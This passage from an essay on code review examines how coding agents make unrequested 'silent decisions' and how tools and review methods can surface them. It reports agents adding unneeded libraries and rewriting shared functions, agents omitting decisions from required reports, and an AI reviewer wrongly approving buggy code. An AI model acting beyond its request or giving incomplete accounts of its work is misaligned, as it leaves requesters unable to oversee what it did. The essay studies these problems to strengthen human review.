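On the other hand, extras may really have been rare at IBM. In the project that Fagan studied most closely, programmers started from a design so detailed that each statement corresponded to three to ten code instructions. This left them much less to decide than a one-sentence request leaves a coding agent. They also had to write every extra line by hand. So even if IBM's inspectors missed hardly any extras, we could infer little from that about reviewers of AI work today.

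The inspectors did sometimes question the design itself. In the last entry in the sample list of errors, an inspector noted that the design should allow for a full stop in a surname, a case the specification did not cover.

Later researchers often used categories that make unneeded code harder to count. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) describes a common scheme that classes each defect as an omission, where something is missing, or a commission, where something present should be different. Wrong code and unneeded code both count as commissions, so even if a reviewer reported every unneeded addition, the published figures would not show it.

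### What reviews change

Mäntylä and Lassenius defined defects more broadly than Fagan did, counting anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. They examined nine reviews at companies, which had found 388 defects, and 23 by students, which had found 371. About 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior, but fixing them made the code easier to understand or change.

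Other studies found much the same. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) classified over 1,400 changes that developers made during reviews in two projects. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 75% of these changes concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh et al., 2015) studied 11,736 reviews in Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and found that reviewers mostly raised matters such as documentation and rarely incorrect logic.

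These results count against the strong version of the checklist claim. A request for a CSV export doesn't specify clear names or short functions, but most of reviewers' comments are about such things. Reviewers evidently apply their own standards as well as comparing the code with the ticket.

However, most of these standards concern how the code is written, not what it does. A reviewer may ask the author to replace 10,000 with a named constant, such as MAX_ROWS, but never ask whether the export should have a maximum. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* points out that a reviewer can often comment on naming or readability from the diff alone, but needs to understand the whole change and its behaviour to find functional defects. To question the row cap, the reviewer also needs to know something about the shop and its customers.

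Concern for maintainability should help reviewers most with additions. Somebody will have to maintain the new library and the rewritten date function, so a reviewer who cares about maintenance has a reason to object to them. That concern should help less with the choices about the time zone, the cancelled orders and the row cap, because well-written code can contain all of them.

Comments also give an incomplete picture of what a review achieves. Beller and colleagues found that 10 to 22% of the changes made during reviews did not result from an explicit comment, and that developers discarded 7 to 35% of the comments. For example, an author might reread the diff and remove an unneeded library, undoing a silent decision that no comment mentions.

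Reviewers also miss many ordinary bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the code that reviewers approved. If reviewers caught only half of all consequential silent decisions, they would be doing about as well as the Mozilla reviewers did on bugs. To show that the request causes these misses, researchers would have to show that reviewers do worse on silent decisions than on equally serious problems with what was requested.

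### Questions about intent

The main evidence against the thesis is that reviewers often ask authors why they did something. A question such as "Why does this stop at 10,000?" is enough to reveal a silent decision. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers, nevertheless cites research by Bacchelli and Bird in which questions about intent were among the most frequent comments, along with style corrections and minor improvements.

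Reviewers seem to ask fewer of these questions about agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) collected 278,790 conversations, each attached to particular lines of a change, from 300 GitHub projects. A language model sorted the first comment of each conversation into one of nine types, including "understanding", which covers questions about context, reasons, design decisions or intent.

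| First comment by a human reviewer | On code by people | On code by agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeks understanding | 31% | 17% |
| Contains a question of any kind | about 43% | about 23% |
| Makes a suggestion without asking a question or naming a weakness | 11.7% | 32.6% |

Reviewers appear to question people but give instructions to agents. This change is worrying if questions are how reviewers discover unrequested choices.

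This does not necessarily mean that reviewers care less about agents' reasons. Agarwal and colleagues found that the person reviewing an agent's change is often the one who requested it, and that person does not need to ask what it is for. Reviewers may also see little point in asking an agent for its reasons when they can tell it to do something else, for example by writing "Remove the row limit" instead of "Why is there a row limit?"

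The two groups of conversations also differ in ways unrelated to reviewers' attitudes. Zhong and colleagues compared 116,874 conversations about people's code with 6,519 about agents' code, and agents may receive simpler tasks that raise fewer questions. The figures are shares of comments, so they don't show how many questions reviewers asked per change. They also exclude everything after the first comment in each conversation, although conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer on average. Labelling errors by the language model are a less likely explanation, since its labels agreed well with a researcher's hand labels for 383 of the comments.

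Some reviewers do comment on the scope of agents' work. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues describe, a reviewer asked an agent to move its changes to one component into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create it, then said it could not create pull requests, and the discussion went on for 16 turns. In another example from the study, a reviewer asked why a change removed a mock credential. Comments like these would be very unusual if the strong version of the thesis were right.

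Reviewers of agents' code comment on more than whether it works. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agents' pull requests. Reviewers frequently raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security.

These comments show that reviewers can look beyond the request, but not how often they do so when it matters, because nobody knows how many similar choices in the same changes passed without comment. A reviewer who asks about one removed credential may have missed five others.

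AI reviewers are unlikely to make up for any decline in human questions. In data from Zhong and colleagues, over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or reported defects, so fewer than 5% could have been questions about what the author intended.

### What reviewers say they require

Surveys suggest that reviewers know about some of these problems. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries described what makes an AI-written pull request worth their time. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who responds to comments, and someone who will take responsibility for the code after the merge. A reviewer who insists on a limited scope and an explanation has a decent chance of catching the rewritten date function.

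In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report how 239 practitioners compared their standards for AI-written and human-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would withhold approval from an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More respondents also regarded their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI-written pull requests (55.2%) than for human-written ones (28.5%).

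These descriptions reflect what reviewers think they do, and experiments suggest they may be too flattering. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues also said they had been more thorough than the recordings showed.

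Strict standards for doubtful code also help only if the reviewer has a doubt. A reviewer who never approves a change with an unresolved question can still approve the CSV export, because they didn't think to ask about cancelled orders.

### Meeting the request without understanding the code

Reviewers can question a choice only if they know it was made. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people know code that an agent wrote for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board with two symbols placed per turn.

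The researchers randomly gave each student one of two AI tools. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files, presented its edits as diffs to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write the code or adapt the snippets themselves. The researchers scored each game on 15 rules taken from the task description, so the rules were effectively requested items.

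Students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, with only a few snippets on screen. Some questions asked which functions and page elements the code contained. Others asked what a particular piece was for, or what would happen if someone changed it.

The students with the agent satisfied more of the rules and finished sooner, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Satisfying more rules was not associated with understanding the code better. So a person can look at diffs and accept them, end up with a program that does what the task required, and still have a poor understanding of what it contains.

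The lack of understanding also hurt the students' later work. All students next had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better overall, apparently because they started with more complete games. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, the agent users did worse.

Students who copied the task description into the prompt or automatically accepted edits understood their code least. They may have been less interested in the task to begin with, so this doesn't show that more active reviewing would have helped.

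The experiment compared writing code with reviewing it, not two ways of reviewing. People unsurprisingly remember more about code they wrote themselves, and a student may have considered a choice carefully and then forgotten the function's name. The students also didn't know that questions would follow, and they weren't responsible for the game afterwards. A professional who has to maintain the code might read the diffs more carefully.

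The questions about purpose and behaviour all concerned code that fulfilled a stated requirement, such as centring the page, and the questions as a whole did not single out silent decisions. If students understood even the requested code poorly, they probably did not know the unrequested parts well either, but Balepur and colleagues did not test that.

### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have compared how often reviewers catch problems with requested items and how often they catch equally important silent decisions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* includes a table of eight closely related studies of trust, validation and review. Their designs range from changing the apparent author of the code to interviewing developers, but none compares properties that a request mentioned with properties it left out.

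No existing experiment has everything this comparison needs. Braz and colleagues compared two flaws in 2021, but one was easier to recognise than the other, and no request mentioned either. Their 2022 experiment varied the reviewers' instructions but not the task description. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order included no silent decision.

The flaws being compared must be equally important, because reviewers would be right to give more attention to worse problems. If they noticed a missing export button but overlooked dates in UTC, the reason might be that the missing button makes the export useless, while the UTC dates only inconvenience the accountant. The fairest comparison would give two groups of reviewers the same code, which caps exports at 10,000 rows. One group would see a request that requires exports to include every order, and the other would see a request that leaves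 this open.

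## Bringing decisions to the human before the code is written

If the agent had asked about the row cap first, nobody would have to find it in a diff. "Some customers have more than 10,000 orders. Should the export include them all?" takes a few seconds to read, and the answer makes the limit part of the request, so a reviewer can check it. Several research groups and companies have built tools on this idea. Their results are mostly encouraging, but they depend on the agent recognising that there is something to ask.

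### Yes/no questions in Aporia

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that asks developers about design decisions before an agent writes any code. The developer types in a goal, and Aporia asks yes/no questions, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.

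In the paper's example, a developer is adding access control to a program that manages conference submissions. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. The developer answers yes and, now thinking about anonymity, adds a comment that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either.

The answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list the developer can edit at any time. The developer can also add decisions that Aporia did not ask about. Aporia writes automated tests for each decision. When the developer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the code and runs the tests against it.

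For the CSV export, Aporia could ask whether the file should include cancelled orders. Aporia would be less useful for the new software library, because it only handles decisions about behaviour that a test can check.

To evaluate Aporia, the researchers recruited 14 programmers, six of them professionals and the rest students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, in varying order. One task was to control who could see which information about a paper, and the other was to show administrators a ranked list of people eligible to review it. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code mainly wrote a plan for the participant to approve and only occasionally asked questions.

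After each task, participants had to describe the policies they had implemented, without looking at the code or the running program. The researchers converted each description into a grid with one policy per cell. They made a second grid from the code and compared the two cell by cell. These are three cells from one participant's grids:

| Policy | Participant's description | Code | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
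| Can reviewers see the authors' names? | No | No | Match |
| Can unrelated users open the paper? | No | Yes | Contradiction |
| Can reviewers see the paper's status? | Not mentioned | Yes | Undescribed |

Participants described about 11 policies with either tool. With Claude Code, an average of 12.1% of the described policies contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. That is a reduction of about 61%, but the paper reports 79%, from a statistical model that also accounts for the task and the order of the tools. The difference was significant, so Aporia probably helped people know what their programs did.

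The result for undescribed policies was weaker. Code written with Claude Code contained an average of 2.57 such policies and code written with Aporia contained 1.71, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.124). The data are compatible with anything from a 60% reduction to a 12% increase.

Undescribed policies matter most here because they are the closest thing in the study to silent decisions. A participant whose description contradicts the code has at least thought about the policy and could check it, while one who omits a policy, even when asked to describe them all, may never have considered it. For example, one participant did not say how the program ranked reviewers, and the code sorted them alphabetically.

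The measure may overstate how much participants missed, because they may have known about some of these policies and forgotten to write them down, or thought them too obvious to mention. It may also understate it, because the grids covered only access to papers and the choice of reviewers, so a new library or a rewritten shared function would not have counted.

Other results suggest that Aporia did make people consider more. Participants made about three times as many decisions with it as with Claude Code, and nine of them said it raised points they hadn't thought of. But they could not describe noticeably more policies afterwards. Some of the extra decisions may have been about matters outside the grids, and participants may have answered some questions with little thought. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

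### Plans and specifications

Many coding agents can write a plan before they start. The agent reads the codebase and describes what it intends to do, the developer corrects or approves the plan, and the agent carries it out. This takes little effort, and a developer who reads the plan carefully can catch a bad choice before any code depends on it.

But plans tend to bury choices in prose. *Beyond Code Generation* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which five students built small interactive programs with ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks. The chatbots' overviews of the code usually left out critical decisions and assumptions. When an overview did include them, they were typically in the middle of several paragraphs, and the students almost never read closely enough to find them.

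The Claude Code half of the Aporia experiment provides two measured results for plan approval, the 12.1% of contradictions and the 2.57 undescribed policies. No group worked without a plan, so these figures don't show whether approving one is better than nothing. But seven participants began to doubt their designs while filling in the survey about Claude Code, which did not happen with Aporia. One of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

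An approved plan can also make a later review worse. Suppose the ninth paragraph of the plan for the CSV export limits files to 10,000 rows, and the developer approves the plan without reading that far. A colleague who compares the code with the plan will find the limit in both and reasonably conclude that somebody wanted it.

A written specification can avoid part of this problem by listing open questions separately. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes such a process at the software company Salesforce:

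1. An agent writes a specification that includes its assumptions, unresolved questions and criteria for success.
2. It writes a plan that has to cite evidence from the codebase, and a second agent looks for invented files and unnecessary additions.
3. The criteria for success become tests, and only then does an agent write the code.
4. Other agents review the result and check that every criterion has a test.

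The first version sent almost every open question to a person, including which command ran the tests. The team therefore separated *lookup* questions, whose answers are already in the code or its documentation, from *judgement* questions, which searching can't settle. Agents now answer lookup questions themselves and send only judgement questions to people.

Salesforce tried this on a control for removing the link between a property and a data field. The team was asked only whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text around it. They chose to clear everything, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the agents corrected the specification and the tests before writing the code. A second piece of work required no human input.

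This is a company's account of two tasks, and it doesn't report how many choices the agents wrongly treated as things they could look up. That mistake is easy to make. If the rest of the shop's software stores dates in UTC, an agent could cite a dozen files to support using UTC in the export, and the accountant would still get the wrong year for an order placed on New Year's Eve.

### Clarifying questions

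An agent can also simply ask about whatever it finds unclear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much this helps on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, another AI model that knew the full requirements. The researchers then tested the finished software. They compared four conditions for two of the models:

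| Share of tasks passing every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Clearly, asking helps, but the jump from 6% to 49% probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary requester. To pass the tests, the program had to run in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, which the agent often had to learn from the client. A program built on other sensible choices could fail. The simulated client also had an answer for every requirement, while a shop owner may never have thought about time zones.

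The agents also stopped asking too early. Across nine models, excluding conversations of unusual length, they ended the conversation with complete information about only 34 to 54% of the initially hidden requirements. The researchers had identified these requirements from real conversations between clients and freelancers, so the benchmark would not include a choice that neither party had raised or implied.

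Asking before coding worked better than asking throughout, even though some questions arise only during the work. Li and colleagues suggest this is because agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when they keep revising their own code.

But asking before looking at anything doesn't work either. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions that prevented a correct solution, and a tool for asking a simulated human. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these problems when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. This is consistent with the SWE-Clar result, because those agents could inspect the supplied files before asking. The best time to ask is probably after exploring the codebase and before writing any code.

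Even with access to everything, the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested asked about only 24 to 36% of the problems in their software engineering tasks. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that an agent that can ask questions will not always ask when it should.

Agents seem especially likely to miss unstated restrictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or removed them. Unclear constraints lowered the share of completed tasks by just 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. (The tasks included tools that tempted agents to break the rules, so the figure would probably be lower in ordinary work.)

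The researchers then estimated what would happen if somebody answered the agents' questions. For every run in which an agent had asked something, they substituted the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. This recovered some unfinished work but left most of the violations in place, probably because an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and asks, while an agent unaware of a restriction can keep working. Similarly, the agent can finish the CSV export without considering who will see the email addresses in it.

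Asking fewer questions can help a coding agent about as much as asking more. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about programming problems from which they had removed information. A separate coding agent solved 22.4% of the problems without any answers and 41.6% with the original descriptions. It solved 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's, although CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

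Part of the training rewarded CLARITI for asking questions the user could answer. Without that reward, the coding agent solved only 24.4% of its tasks, hardly more than with no questions. A requester who gets five questions about the internals of the export may be unable to answer any of them, and may pay less attention to a sixth about cancelled orders.

### Marking choices as the code appears

A tool can also show the developer a choice at the moment the model makes it. Language models write code in small pieces called tokens, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses these probabilities to find the alternatives the model nearly chose. A second model judges whether each alternative would change how the program behaves. The tool highlights the important choices, and the developer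 can open a list of alternatives with short explanations and pick a different one. The model then rewrites the code that follows.

The researchers had 18 programmers, mostly students, complete two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. They chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Solutions written with HiLDe had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities, 31% fewer than the average of 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. For example, every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, while HiLDe listed stronger methods at the point where the code scrambled the password.

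This fits the psychological explanation that people overlook choices because the alternatives aren't shown. The ordinary assistant also let participants flip through up to five complete versions of the code, but many struggled to tell how these differed or which was better. Anaya González and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the model's uncertainty, without more information, was no better than no highlighting. HiLDe combines better highlighting with alternatives and explanations, so its results don't show which of these made the difference.

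However, participants took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant, and three found HiLDe overwhelming at times. The extra time and effort are reasonable for a function that stores passwords, but an 800-line change could contain hundreds of such choices. HiLDe also cannot offer an alternative that the model gave almost no probability. No participant using HiLDe fully protected their code against one type of file-path attack, although they often chose a safer alternative from its list. One participant using the ordinary assistant did, after consulting outside documentation.

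Pail, the tool that Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built after their preliminary study, suggests other ways to frame the problem, keeps track of requirements and lists decisions that the model made without input from the user. All 11 people who tried it found at least one alternative they hadn't considered that influenced their design. But they struggled to handle the amount of information and to keep up with the model's changes to the code. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how many decisions people still missed.

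### Keeping a record

Software teams have long written *architecture decision records*, short documents that state a choice, the reasons for it and usually the alternatives. An agent could write one for each important choice and submit it with the code or, preferably, before writing any. With a record such as "Exports include cancelled orders. Alternative: leave them out", a reviewer doesn't have to imagine the missing condition.

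No published experiment appears to have measured whether such records help people catch agents' unrequested choices. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) comes closest to recommending such records. It suggests that tools should link a model's design suggestions to the rest of the project and keep them traceable as the design changes, which may make the suggestions easier to verify.

Participants rated the usefulness of Aporia's Decision Bank, a kind of decision record, at 4.4 out of 5. They gave the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that people will use a record only if they can take it in at a glance. People would probably read a folder of long documents no more carefully than they read a long plan.

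Records also depend on the agent identifying what it decided. The AI analysts that Balaji and colleagues studied left some decisions out of their reports, even though they were instructed to document every one.

### How often developers want to be asked

Every question a coding agent asks interrupts somebody. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the codebase (12 of 21).

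The sample is small, and what people say they want may differ from what helps them. Still, the answers suggest that most developers would accept a short list of questions at a natural pause, such as after the agent has explored the codebase. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 users in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints over confirming everything at the end.

Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to check in with the developer. It estimates whether a check-in is needed from 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar actions. In a small test with 11 actions and an invented cautious developer, Hedwig checked in on all four actions that an AI judge considered important, plus two others. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written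 rules, checked in on two of the four. For an invented permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code did not check in.

Learning from approvals is risky when people don't notice some of the choices in what they approve. A developer who approves a change without seeing the row cap has not agreed to the row cap, but Hedwig counts the approval as a reason to ask less often. In the paper's example, five approvals of changes to a utility file make check-ins on that file less likely. The shop's shared date function is also in a utility file.

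### Which decisions deserve a question

A sensible rule would weigh three things: how much it costs to reverse the decision later, how many people or parts of the program it reaches, and how likely the requester is to disagree. As a rough calculation, a question is worth asking when

*p* × *L* > *q*

where *p* is the probability that the requester would choose differently, *L* is the loss if the agent guesses wrong, and *q* is the cost of asking. *L* includes both the work of reversing the decision and any harm before somebody notices, which usually grows with reach. If a question takes two minutes and a wrong guess costs three hours, asking pays off when the chance of disagreement is above about 1 in 90. If a wrong button label takes two minutes to fix, asking never pays off.

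The calculation needs three adjustments. A question is worth less if the requester probably can't answer it. The downside of asking, *q*, also grows with each additional question, because people start clicking "yes", so the agent should ask only the few most valuable questions, even if others pass the test on their own. Requesters also want to make some decisions themselves, even if they would choose what the agent chose. A team can list these in advance, for example anything that involves personal data or prices.

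An agent should also consider whether it needs to make the choice at all. Three of the six silent decisions in the CSV export are additions, and leaving them out requires no attention from the requester.

| Decision | Cost of reversal | Reach | Chance of disagreement | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000-row limit | Moderate, since large files need a different design | Customers with many orders | High | Ask |
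| Cancelled orders | Low in the code, higher once people have used the totals | Every customer with a cancelled order | Moderate | Ask |
| Dates in UTC | Low in the code, higher once the accounts are closed | Every file | Moderate | Ask |
| Email addresses | Impossible for files people have already downloaded | Shared accounts | Moderate | Leave them out |
| New library | Grows as more code uses it | The whole product | Moderate | Use the language's own tools |
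| Rewritten date function | High if invoices change | Every feature that uses it | High | Leave the function alone |

That leaves three questions, which a developer could answer in a minute or two. For smaller choices such as the file name, the agent can pick a default and add a line to the decision record. Hedwig has a similar middle category, in which it acts but shows the developer a one-line summary.

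The entries in the table are guesses about an imaginary shop, and no one has tested whether agents can apply such a rule well. Agents can learn a lot about reach and reversal from the codebase, for instance by checking which features call the date function. The chance of disagreement is harder to estimate because it often depends on facts outside the code, such as how the accountant works. When an agent has no basis for an estimate, it should probably ask if the decision is hard to reverse or affects many people.

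The rule also does nothing for choices the agent doesn't recognise. If the agent includes cancelled orders because it never thought to exclude them, it will neither ask about them nor mention them in the record before the code reaches the reviewer.

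## Ways of reviewing that look beyond the request

Some silent decisions will reach the reviewer no matter how many questions the agent asks first. Since the 1980s, software engineers have tried to get reviewers to read more actively, mostly when reviewing designs and requirements written by people. Ideas for reviewing AI-written changes are newer, and hardly anyone has tested them.

### Questions that need more than a "yes"

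*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed designs while rebuilding the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft as an experiment. Parnas and Weiss considered ordinary design reviews shallow. Reviewers received far more documentation than they could read, then attended a large meeting where anyone unsure of the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. Subtle errors that rested on unstated assumptions went unnoticed.

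In an *active design review*, the designers ask the reviewers questions that they can answer only by studying the design. A reviewer can answer "yes" to "Is there an assumption that justifies this function?" without reading anything. The project's questionnaire instead asked "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?", so the reviewer had to find them. Other questions could require writing a program that used the design. For the CSV export, a weak question would be "Are the dates correct?" A better one would be "In which time zone does the file give an order's date, and which line of code sets it?"

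The designers also listed their main assumptions separately. One function reported to other programs whether the system was in a particular mode, and the designers listed the assumption that changes of mode could be treated as instantaneous. Without that sentence, a reviewer would have had to think to ask what the function returned during a change. Parnas and Weiss point out that people who don't program can also check such lists. For instance, the shop's accountant could not review the export code but could object to "Dates are in UTC".

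Each reviewer had a narrow job that suited their expertise. To check internal consistency, the project chose programmers who didn't need to know the particular devices, and Parnas and Weiss thought this ignorance might even help. This slightly supports having someone read a change without knowing what the requester wanted.

Reviewing by questionnaire depends on someone thinking of the right questions. Parnas and Weiss therefore also asked a few people for overall reviews, in case the questionnaires had missed something. A questionnaire is more likely to miss something if a coding agent writes the questions about its own change.

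Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors than a conventional review would have. But they give no counts, and no second group reviewed the same designs in the conventional way, so their claim rests on their experience with one project.

### Reading for one purpose

In a controlled experiment in 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, look for faults in requirements documents. Some students used no particular method, some used a checklist, and some used a *scenario*, a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. Students with scenarios found roughly 35% more faults, while those with checklists did no better than those with no method. Concentrating on one class of fault did not make students worse at finding the others.

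A later replication with professional developers found a similar advantage for scenarios, but replications with students in Italy and Sweden found no clear advantage.

In a related method, *perspective-based reading*, each reviewer reads as someone who will have to use the document, such as a tester who must write test cases from it. *Active design reviews*, course material from the University of Washington, gives Boehm and Basili's rule of thumb that such reviews catch 35% more defects than undirected ones. Basili also worked on the 1995 experiment, so this figure may not be independent confirmation.

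These studies counted faults, so they don't show that either method exposes silent decisions. But perspectives seem well suited to finding them, because a reviewer can choose people the request did not mention. Someone reading the CSV export as the accountant would try to add up a year's sales and notice the cancelled orders and the UTC dates. A customer with 14,000 orders would reach the row cap. The colleague who maintains the invoices would want to know why the date function had changed. But the choice of perspectives largely determines what the review finds, and a reviewer who has never met the accountant may not think to include the accountant's perspective.

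### What a checklist leaves out

Checklists take less effort than either method, but the evidence for them is weak. They made no measurable difference in the 1995 experiment or in *Less is More*, but they did help in visual search when people had to answer separately for each target.

A checklist might also narrow attention to what it names. The fault tree experiments support this worry, since people hardly noticed when whole branches were missing. The 1995 experiment is evidence against it, because students with a narrow scenario found as many of the faults outside it as other students did. It is therefore unclear whether checklists narrow attention in code review, and the answer may depend on whether reviewers think the list is complete.

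A checklist can name places where silent decisions are common, such as limits, time zones, personal data, new libraries and code that other features share, although it can't name the particular decisions in a change that nobody has read yet. Active design reviews suggest asking the reviewer for a fact about each place. The question "What is the largest export, and what happens to the rest?" is much harder to answer carelessly than a box labelled "Limits checked" is to tick.

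### Reading the change before the request

The remaining methods are proposals. Existing research makes each plausible, but there is no good evidence that any of them finds silent decisions.

The simplest way is to read the diff before the request. With the title, description and ticket out of sight, the reviewer writes down the choices the diff contains, then opens the request and crosses off the ones it settled. Any that remain may be silent decisions. Reading in this order makes the reviewer explain why a new library, for example, is there. Reviewers ordinarily start from the request and look for the code that matches it, which gives them no reason to look at the library.

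One argument for reviewing code without seeing the request comes from a suggestive psychological finding that people given a list of specific targets miss more of the general ones. The drawback is that the request helps reviewers understand the code. Without it, a reviewer could spend ten minutes working out what one sentence would have explained, and then have less energy for the rest of the review.

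Almost every line of code involves a choice, so the reviewer needs a rule for which choices to record. One reasonable rule is to record only those that affect a customer, a colleague or another part of the product, such as the row cap but not variable names.

The method has two other weaknesses. Reading the code first does not make a missing condition visible, so the reviewer may still overlook the cancelled orders. And a developer who wrote the request cannot forget it. Many agent pull requests are examined only by the person who started the agent, and those developers need either a colleague to review the code or a different method.

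### A list of decisions from a second AI

A second AI could write the list instead. Balaji and colleagues used language models to extract decisions from data analysis code, so the task is feasible, although their results varied considerably by model.

The second AI should describe the decisions without judging them, so that a person can check them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The code gave jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30, the reverse of the international rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the function five times, and each time it said that the swapped values were the rule and that the code was correct. That verdict alone would have given a pilot nothing to check, but the description "Jets carry 45 minutes of reserve fuel, piston aircraft 30" would have given them a good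 chance of spotting the mistake.

Likewise, an AI asked to find problems in the shop's export may decide that UTC is good practice and leave it out of its report. If it has to list every choice that affects the exported file, the time zone should appear whether or not the AI approves of it.

Each entry in a list of decisions should also point to a line of code. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one AI agent reviewed code and a second criticised the review until they agreed. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. When Qiu and Gill required agents to cite specific code for disputed points, the reviews matched human reviewers' comments better. Their F1 score, which balances missed comments against superfluous ones, rose from 0.457 to 0.533 on 100 pull requests. It may be best not to let agents negotiate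 over a list of decisions, since one could talk the other out of an entry the requester would have wanted to see.

Like a long plan, a long list can hide the important entries, but a short list is also risky because people may assume it includes everything that matters.

### Comparing several solutions

A team can also give the same request to several agents, or to one agent several times, and look for differences. If one version of the export stops at 10,000 rows and another does not, the request evidently left the row limit open. The reviewer can export the same test account from each version and compare the files for differences in columns, dates and cancelled orders, without comparing the code line by line. The test account has to be large enough to expose a cap, though, and programs that use different libraries can still produce identical files.

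The weakness is that agents often share a default. Suppose a decision has two options and an agent chooses the more common one with probability *a*. The probability that *k* independent attempts include both options is

1 − *a*^*k* − (1 − *a*)^*k*

| How often the agent makes the common choice | Chance that three attempts differ | Chance that five attempts differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 94% |
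| 90% | 27% | 41% |
| 99% | 3% | 5% |

So the comparison finds choices the agent makes inconsistently, which aren't necessarily the ones the requester would object to. If agents use UTC 99% of the time, five versions of the export will almost certainly all use it, and the accountant will have the same problem with each.

Repeated attempts by the same model seem to share mistakes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) replayed real changes from a production codebase with several models. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol omitted the same instruction to users in four attempts at four different effort settings. Using models from different companies should therefore reveal more, but it doesn't solve the problem, because no model passed on another of the changes.

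If a team generates several solutions and adopts whatever most of them do, it would hide the differences the method is meant to expose. Zietsman cites research on a "popularity trap", in which models converge on the same plausible but wrong answer and a majority vote discards the few correct ones.

### Asking the approver to predict what happens

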